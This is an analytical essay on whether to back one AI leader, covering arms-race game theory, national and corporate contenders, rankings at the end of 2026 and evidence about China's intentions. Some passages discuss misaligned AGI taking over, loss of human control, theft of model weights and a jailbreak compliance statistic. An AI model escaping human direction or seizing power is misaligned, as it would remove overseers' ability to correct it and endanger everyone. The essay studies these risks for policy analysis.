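# Backing a Single AI Leader When You Cannot Choose Who Leads

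## What it means to favour a single AI leader, and who might lead instead

Several strategies for the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) aim to get one project, company or country well ahead of everyone else, so that it can develop the technology carefully with no competitor close behind. Advocates can write, lobby, fund and vote, but they rarely decide who leads, because the lead goes to whoever builds the best systems. These strategies therefore have to be judged partly on what happens if the leader is not the one their advocates had in mind.

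In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast of the coming decade was reportedly read in US policy circles, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote both passages in *Against racing to AGI*.

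Suppose an advocate persuades officials and investors that the first to build AGI will hold a decisive advantage, and that one well-funded national project is the way to get it. Officials in other countries read the same essays and come to believe it too. While Congress spends three years on the budget, another government starts its own project, or private money flows to a domestic company that finishes sooner because it tests its systems less than its competitors do. That government or company builds AGI first. Having no competitors was supposed to let the national project be careful, but the winner may not use that freedom the same way.

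### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The frontier is the set of most capable systems at a given moment, and a lead is how far one actor is ahead of the next. People measure leads in months or in capability, and the two can diverge. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a three-month lead could mean a much larger gap in capability than it did before.

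Unipolarity means that one actor has far more advanced AI than anyone else; its opposite is multipolarity. A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger condition, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2017) that the first superintelligence might gain such an advantage and could then form a "singleton", a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making. How large the lead must be depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. An actor's lead can therefore be too small to create unipolarity, and even the leader in a unipolar world can lack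 a decisive strategic advantage.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A well-aligned system carries out a bad leader's intentions as readily as a good leader's, so progress on alignment does not by itself settle who should lead. Loss of control means that AI systems escape human direction, regardless of who built them.

### Concentration, the favoured actor and racing

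People who want a single leader usually hold three views at once, though someone could hold one without the others. One is that power over advanced AI should be concentrated. A person could believe that without caring who holds the power, or could want an international body to hold it.

Favouring a single AI leader can also mean preferring one particular holder (the favoured actor) over every other possible leader (the disfavoured actors). This preference does not require concentration. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think that American superiority in AI can be beneficial at the margin and that policymakers can do much to protect it. But they expect no lasting dominance from it and reject the idea of a race.

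An actor is racing when it lets the goal of reaching powerful AI before its rivals drive its decisions about speed and safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that, in practice, a racing government avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. A company may race for market share without considering world order.

The distinction between wanting a single leader and wanting a particular one matters most when a disfavoured actor takes the lead. People who favoured a single leader then get concentrated power, but under an actor they didn't want, and the safety work displaced by racing is still lost.

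Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also separate two reasons for racing. The argument from national self-interest holds that a state should race because it would be worse off if another state dominated. Any state can make that argument, so if it justifies racing for Washington, it also does for Beijing. The moral argument further assumes that one particular winner would be much better for the world, for example because liberal democracies are less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. A similar argument can be made for companies. The essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that if some developers learned how to align AI, it would be good for them to reach the dangerous level of capability before developers who do not care about alignment, but ranks this second to everyone cooperating to use the solution.

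### The possible wrong leaders

Most public attention to disfavoured actors goes to rival states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones such as China. US Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

The leader could also be a careless company, which may well be based in the favoured country. An advocate who wants the United States to lead because it will be careful may find that it leads without being careful. Arbel and Tokson quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that acts on that view lacks the caution that made some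 people favour it.

Even if a project has the right legal owner, someone else may give the orders, such as a group of executives, a security service, or a president who ignores the legal limits. How easily this could happen depends partly on how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to achieve domination, which *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls breakout time. The paper asks whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for the leaders of a military coup. If so, formal ownership offers little protection.

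A thief might also come to lead. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. A thief starts roughly even with its victim and needs the skill to run and improve the stolen model. To get ahead, it would presumably also need more computing power or a willingness to skip precautions that the victim still takes. A rival state could well have both, so it might come to lead through theft.

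Finally, the leader could be the AI itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count takeover by misaligned AGI among several independent catastrophic risks, and note that after a loss of control no human group holds the decisive advantage. Such a system might also use its position more ruthlessly than a government would. The United States was the only nuclear power for a few years and did not turn that into permanent rule over everyone else, but Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold humans back in such a position would not apply to an artificial system. One of these is humans' reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI takeover could happen under any leader, including the favoured one, so choosing the right country or company does not rule it out.

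### Who leads at the end of 2026

In late November 2026, American companies led every broad ranking, but their order varied by ranking. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again". Fable 5.2 scores 65 only at its maximum setting. One step down, the top systems all tie at 62, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's newest model.

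The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Gemini 4 Argon had brought Google closer to the front than it had been since February. A month later, the top two were newer models from the same two companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither these two nor four other models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on tasks from its own work. On that evidence, the companies are competing to lead in AI that falls short of AGI.

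The leader varies even more across narrower tests. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, before the November releases, GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch's mathematics index with 170 but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but still rated it bad at software engineering. Google's models took the first three places on the Arena site, where users vote blind on which answer they prefer, in the week to 22 November, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Models from Meta and Anthropic filled the rest of the top ten, and OpenAI had none.

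The highest-ranked Chinese model in that vote, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came 22nd. Arena measures taste more than ability, but American models also led on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that tests reasoning, programming and accuracy. In November, Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62 on SuperCLUE and the highest Chinese entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). The gap is smaller in some specialities, such as front-end web development, where Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered Arena's ranking in ninth place.

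*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models in the United States. China, by contrast, has dozens of companies with competitive models, some with unlikely origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it ranked in the top three by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking may reflect a low price as much as quality. Even so, Gul is right that China would stay near the frontier if one or two of its developers failed, and that outsiders have trouble guessing which developer will matter next.

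The present ranking is reassuring for someone who favours the United States, although Gul notes that commentators disagree over whether its lead is weeks or months. It offers very little reassurance to someone who favours a particular company, because first place has been passing between three companies within weeks.

### Whether there is a finishing line

Calling AI development a race implies that it will end, whereas a ranking can keep changing indefinitely. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and compared the task to the space race, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the US government as treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Critics of the word "race" deny that any such line exists. Arbel and Tokson write that AI has no equivalent of the flag on the Moon. A state with a better system has a temporary advantage,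 and its rivals soon have something similar. To win for good, it would have to use that advantage to disable its competitor permanently, by conquest, by destroying the competitor's capacity for AI research, or by a threat of annihilation credible enough to keep it subordinate. Arbel and Tokson think that officials who mean this by "winning" should have to defend it openly.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues from history that being first with most technologies does not change the balance of power. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power stayed the same and every developed country now has electricity. Cars and computers followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Stealth aircraft left America's rivals with somewhat inferior planes, and the essay predicts that AI will be more like that, with a two-year gap meaning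 somewhat worse AI.

The critics allow one exception, and it is the main point in dispute. An AI system good enough to improve itself might enter a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next, and a country six months behind could then find it impossible to catch up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the returns would compound like this. They argue that technologies normally run into diminishing returns, and that hardware and electricity would come to limit growth. Unless growth is exponential, they say, rivals would catch up soon after their own systems enter the loop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the gap. A developer at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

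Electricity, cars and bombers are weak evidence because none of them could do research on its own successor. They show what happens with ordinary technologies, and the people who want to race for AGI mostly deny that AGI will be one. But their case depends on AGI being different. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race requires a defined goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only clear candidate in AI. AGI itself would be a poor goal state, since people disagree about what counts as AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is a much stricter standard than matching skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work.

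Others accept the word "race" but see more than one. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including the races to bring AI into national-security organisations and into the wider economy. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a US House committee in April 2026, said that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered. On this view, one country can have the best models while another makes more use of its own, so there need not be a single leader.

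How much it matters that the wrong actor leads depends heavily on whether the AI race has a finish line. If it has none, others can reverse a disfavoured actor's lead, but a favoured actor's lead would not secure much either. If self-improving AI creates one, who crosses it first could matter enormously. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that developers are also least likely to keep control in that scenario, because they would have no chance to correct the system at one level of capability before it reached the next.

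## The argument for backing a leader, and the premise about control that it needs

In the years before 2024, many people who talked about an AI race meant ordinary economic competition. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the newer idea of a race for lasting dominance mainly to two essays from 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence first. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead. His company, Anthropic, turned the case into a policy position in *2028*, published in May 2026.

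The three versions share most of their reasoning. Powerful AI is near and may give its owner a decisive advantage. Someone will build it no matter what any one country does. The possible leaders differ greatly in how careful they are and what they value, and a large lead would give a good leader time to make the technology safe. On this reasoning, anyone who can help the better actor get ahead should do so.

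### The case for helping the better actor

Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, according to Lawfare. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if more computing power keeps making AI more capable for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Short timelines matter to the argument because they make today's front-runners the likely winners and leave little time for diplomacy. Many researchers have expected a longer wait. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they add that estimates have fallen quickly since. Mateusz points out that the longer AGI takes, the more historical accidents will influence who develops it first.

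Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's 20 to 30 years did. If AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive. He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear power, using better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to find its submarines and missile launchers. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

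Mateusz also uses Iraq as an example, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, but to show that a much stronger country can still fail to impose the political order it wants. He calls all three wars abject failures, which is too strong for Iraq, where the 2003 invasion removed the government. But defeating an army is easier than making a country adopt your values, and advocates who want democratic values to shape the future need more than a military victory. Some analysts doubt even the military claim. Rendall and colleagues report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence.

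The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway rests mostly on expectations about China. Aschenbrenner predicted an all-out effort once the Chinese Communist Party understood what AGI would mean. He thought that China's chips were good enough, that it could steal the algorithms it lacked, and that it could outbuild the United States because in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole US has. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would suspect the other of cheating. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would keep developing it if democratic ones stopped.

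Aschenbrenner thinks it matters who leads. He fears a dictator whose robot police and soldiers never refuse an order and whose lie detectors find every dissenter. Neither a coup nor a revolt could end such a regime. He prefers democracy because he does not know which values are right, American ones included, and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

Anthropic also offers evidence about how careful Chinese developers are. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. Under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these companies. The figures also describe how companies release their models, which is weak evidence of how a government would use a decisive advantage.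 The argument that a one-party state faces fewer checks on its power is stronger and does not depend on these figures.

Part of the argument for backing a leader is that a lead gives it time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines "cashing in" some of the lead by delaying six months in the middle of the self-improvement loop to make sure that the systems can be trusted, or by moving much of the computing power from capabilities to alignment. A country two years ahead could delay six months and keep three-quarters of its lead, while a country two months ahead would fall four months behind. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that in a closer contest companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. However, a lead does not guarantee that the leader will use the extra time for safety.

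The advocates also have plans for using the lead. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use military superiority and an offer to share the benefits of AI to make joining better for its rivals than competing. In the 2026 essay he added that members must reject AI-powered repression, and that he would like the whole world to join eventually. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation.

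Anthropic thinks less in terms of a final victory. It uses the word "race" but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line. It expects a continuing contest in which spreading AI through the economy and selling it abroad also matter.

### The missing premise

Even if all these claims are true, the conclusion does not follow, because advocates can only change the odds of who leads, and their efforts also affect what happens if someone else does. The argument also needs the premise that these efforts raise the favoured actor's chance of leading by enough to outweigh the harm they do if someone else leads.

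Let p be the chance that the favoured actor leads if the advocate does nothing, and q the chance if the advocate acts. Let F and D be the value of the outcome under the favoured actor and under a disfavoured one if the advocate does nothing, and F* and D* the same values if the advocate acts. Acting is better on average only if

(q − p)(F* − D*) > p(F − F*) + (1 − p)(D − D*)

The left side is the gain from changing who leads, and the right side is the average damage the effort would do if the odds of who leads stayed the same.

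An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this can be. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 points if the favoured actor leads and 40 if its rival does, and the favoured actor has a 60% chance of leading. The average is then 76. A campaign that raises the chance to 65% and has no other effect raises the average to 79. But suppose the campaign also convinces the rival that everything depends on being first, so the rival cuts its testing and a world under its leadership is worth only 30. The average then falls to 75.5. To break even, the campaign would have to raise the favoured actor's chance by almost six percentage points instead of five. If racing also makes the favoured leader less careful, the campaign has to raise the chance even further.

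Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic estimates these quantities. Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all", which is a reason to try to win but doesn't show that trying helps. Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it doesn't act and China catches up or nearly does. Anthropic doesn't describe a world in which the United States follows all of Anthropic's recommendations and China leads anyway, or one in which the leader is a reckless American company, though those are the worlds in which the missing premise matters.

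Amodei comes closer to addressing the second possibility in his 2026 essay. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and strengthening outside checks on AI companies. These safeguards would make a bad American leader less dangerous but would do little about a bad leader elsewhere.

### An argument that any contender can use

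Most of this argument, like the one from national self-interest, works as well for Beijing as for Washington. Only the claim about care and values says who should lead, and an adviser in Beijing could argue instead that American dominance would be dangerous and that China must therefore lead. Aschenbrenner's planned deal might strengthen the adviser's case, because it would show Beijing that Washington means to negotiate only after China has lost.

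Mateusz notes that his analysis would apply equally to India and Pakistan if they were the leading rivals. Companies can use the argument too, since any company with a safety team can tell itself that it is the careful one. The physicist Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community whose members think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore prefer that their own in-group, such as their company, build it.

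These arguments are public, whereas private advice to one government might influence only that government. Mateusz finds it ironic that the call on Congress for a new Manhattan Project came in a report that anyone in the Chinese Communist Party can read, when the original project was top secret. If a public argument influences every contender equally, everyone goes faster but each contender's odds of leading stay the same. In the formula, q equals p, so there is no gain to offset any damage.

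The advocates' best answer is that some contenders are less able to respond than others. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China could want AGI just as much and still lack the chips. The United States could then shift the odds by closing gaps in export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. It could also act against distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

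This answer is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that China can make adequate chips and can build power stations faster than America. The case for backing a leader depends on the rival being strong enough to be a threat but too weak to respond effectively. Both can be true for a while, since chips take years to develop, but an advocate should say for how long.

Measures aimed at China also do little to help someone who wants a particular company to lead, because tighter chip controls protect the most careful American developer and the most reckless one alike.

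### At most one winner

Rendall and colleagues object that at most one party can win a race to superintelligence, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They warn that the United States could be overtaken, that a race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI altogether.

The argument does not need a guarantee that the United States will win. People reasonably take risks when the odds are good, and an advocate could admit that the United States might lose while thinking that it probably will not. But the argument does depend on those odds, and on how bad it would be to lose after a race.

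A more damaging point in the same paper is that actors who ignore safety may reach AGI first, because developing it without regard for safety is faster and easier. Rendall and colleagues mention a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete at today's frontier, but the problem applies to the ones that can. The caution that makes an actor worth backing also puts it at a disadvantage. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole an automated AI researcher and took fewer precautions, it could overtake the United States on the way to superintelligence. He proposes securing the laboratories and building a lead large enough to leave time for caution. That works only if the favoured actor can build such a lead without giving up its caution.

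Aschenbrenner assumes that Washington would use its lead to set up a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues also doubt this, because the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global AI dominance but, in their view, has shown little concern about alignment. They see no reason why China would wait peacefully for the United States to finish. So an advocate might succeed in putting the favoured country ahead and still not get the outcome that justified the effort.

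### Being ahead and being better off

Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage, other things being equal.
- The United States can obtain it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing for it is the best American strategy even after allowing for how other countries will react.

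Only the last claim is a recommendation to race, and it is much stronger than the others. Someone could believe that AI will be decisive and that America can build it first, and still think racing would be a mistake.

A race can leave the United States ahead of China but worse off than it would have been without one. During the nuclear arms race, the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, but American cities were in more danger at the end of the decade than at the beginning. AI could produce a similar result if each side built dangerous military systems and neither gained a decisive advantage.

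Mateusz thinks this outcome is likely because he doubts that anyone can gain a decisive advantage any time soon. A smaller advantage would be hard to use. The United States did not try to preserve its nuclear lead in the early 1950s by attacking Moscow, and he sees little reason to expect it to attack China over AI. If it would not use force, its lead would give it some bargaining power until China caught up. Amodei's coalition therefore depends heavily on keeping China from catching up.

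Loss of control is the extreme case, in which being ahead is worth nothing. Mateusz quotes Tegmark's description of the contest as a "suicide race", where both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. Tegmark therefore argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China.

How harmful racing is also depends on what would happen without it. Advocates commonly reply that China would race anyway. If so, China would race unopposed if America held back, and a harmful contest may be better than that. If China would race only in response to America, AI development would be slower and less dangerous without an American race. Mateusz found in early 2025 that AI was one of several priorities for the Chinese leadership, which was mainly interested in specific applications. In October 2026 Rendall and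 colleagues still did not think that China was obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. Anthropic believes that Beijing is highly motivated to lead, and points to the tens of billions of dollars China has spent on AI and chips. But China could spend that much because it wants a strong AI industry, so the spending does not settle whether it is racing for dominance.

### Refusing to choose

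Advocates can also answer that staying neutral is impossible. In its unfavourable scenario for 2028, Anthropic describes an America that "has chosen not to act". Smugglers still supply Chinese developers with chips, data centres abroad still rent them computing power, and distillation continues. Leaving those gaps open helps China catch up in this scenario, even though nobody decided that it should.

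Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That decision affects who leads, as a refusal would have done. Likewise, if everyone in the industry who worries about safety declines to work on the most advanced systems, the people who remain will worry less. An adviser who dislikes the idea of favouring a leader will still influence the outcome by keeping quiet when officials decide on chip exports.

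But it does not follow that racing is the better choice. A person can also support research and safeguards that would help under any leader, rather than race or do nothing. Anyone making this reply must also assume that the advocate has as much influence when acting as when abstaining. If one person's silence could tip the lead to China, that person's campaign could also provoke China. If the person has almost no influence, the benefit and the harm both shrink, and the choice depends on the ratio between them.

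That ratio varies widely between kinds of effort. An essay announcing that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world can be read in Beijing as easily as in Washington, and it gives both governments the same reason to hurry. Stopping chip smuggling directly slows one side, although it may also convince that side that it is in a race.

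## Whether racing and race rhetoric speed up rivals

Provocation happens when one side's racing, or its talk of racing, makes a rival speed up. It starts with a public claim, for example that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, so America must be first. Officials in Beijing may conclude that superintelligence is closer than they thought, that Washington intends to dominate them, or that Washington would never keep a promise to slow down. Each conclusion gives them a reason to spend more on AI. If they do, those who made the claim can point to the spending as proof that they were right.

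In one well-documented case, a Chinese announcement sped up American work on AI. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A US defence secretary called on technology companies to help the military keep up. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, White House adviser David Sacks said it proved that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's rules on AI.

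Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies can therefore provoke their own government, just as a rival country can.

### Two games

Game theory has two standard models of each country's choice between racing and holding back. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model to set out the view they oppose. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

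| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. If these are the payoffs, provocation does no harm, because B would race anyway.

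In a trust dilemma, racing is best only if the other side races. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this describes a race to superintelligence better. Their published table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the table below reverses the order to match the one above.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
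| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still prefers to race, since 1 is better than 0. But if B holds back, A does much better by holding back too. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and a worse one in which both race. The countries could end up racing simply because each expected the other to, so provocation can do enormous harm in this case.

Katzke and Futerman reach this result by reasoning from what advocates of racing believe. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. An advantage that large would require capabilities to grow extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in their country. A country benefits from winning only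 if it avoids all three dangers, which is why racing alone is worth only 2.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. With the new numbers, if player B holds back, player A gets 3 whether or not it races. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse for A and sometimes better, so on these payoffs alone, A has no reason to hold back.

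Their case for restraint therefore rests on the claim that a country that holds back makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. A country that races may convince its opponent that only racing can prevent domination, or, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race regardless, because they think no opponent is certain to.

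Some arithmetic shows how strong this influence must be for holding back to be A's better choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that B races if A does. With the revised payoffs, racing then earns A an average of 1.2 points (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9). Holding back earns 3 points times the chance that B also holds back, so it is better if that chance is above 40%. With the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs the chance must be above 73%, and with Katzke and Futerman's only above 11%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on their numbers for more than the ranking of outcomes, and the same caution applies to these percentages. In all three cases, holding back can be better even if A is not certain that B will do the same, but A needs to know how far its own choice changes B's, which neither paper measures.

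### Which game fits

The games differ in whether a country would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. An essay for the Lowy Institute argues that countries would rather race, because the risk of extinction falls on everyone while the winner keeps the prize. Each state therefore accepts the risk as part of competing. The essay also argues that states will see certain defeat as worse than a likely catastrophe.

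This argument works only if a state's own racing adds little to the risk it faces. But if the rival has stopped, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the state that is still racing, and it could avoid that risk by stopping too. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues more generally that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a catastrophe such as human extinction may be considerably worse than domination by an adversary. A state that believed this might do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

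However, Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first and understand the danger, and leaders may do neither. A leader who expected to control the superintelligence might not count concentrated power at home as a loss, and the Chinese Communist Party has no liberal democracy to lose. A government could also believe that alignment is easy, in which case racing while the other side holds back would look much safer, and the payoffs would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If only one side had those payoffs, it would always prefer to race, and the other side would then race too.

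Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it had put the chance of China building it at 5%, it would have abstained. A speech claiming that China is racing to build superintelligence can raise Washington's estimate of that chance without any change in China, and the American project that follows can raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that the US will build it.

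The trust dilemma is the better description of two governments that both take loss of control seriously, but it fits companies less well. A company that slows down alone can lose customers and staff within months, and it cannot count on its competitors to stop. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. A company's talk of racing China may speed up its domestic competitors even if it has no effect on the Chinese government.

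Provocation might also lead a rival to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or expect to win themselves. Public announcements make the first two less likely. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* describes a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could prompt China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack. Wang had earlier bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

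### Whether China is racing

Racing and race rhetoric can do little to speed China up if it is already racing as hard as it can. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued most persistently that China is not. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he called the story of a race for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost exclusively in the West and often by people who profit from it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. He argues that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

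In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that in 2025 China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, most influential policy advisers doubted that it was imminent, and there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project. The government wanted AI adopted across the economy so that China could move away from low-cost exports.

The newest evidence from Beijing is mostly consistent with this. Transformer's article, which draws on the 2026 paper *When the Chips Are Down* by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, notes that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

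Investment levels support the same conclusion. Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose chief executive wants to build AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and finds no Chinese equivalent of the American boom in data centres. But China may lack the chips for such a boom, so its low spending on computing power is weaker evidence of its aims than the planning documents are.

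There are signs on the other side:

- The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but this is a national plan and it names the goal.
- The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, like Zhipu's, have said that they want to build AGI.
- The Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI, roughly $140 billion.
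- The authorities have told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had listed the free movement of talent between countries as one reason to think no race was under way.

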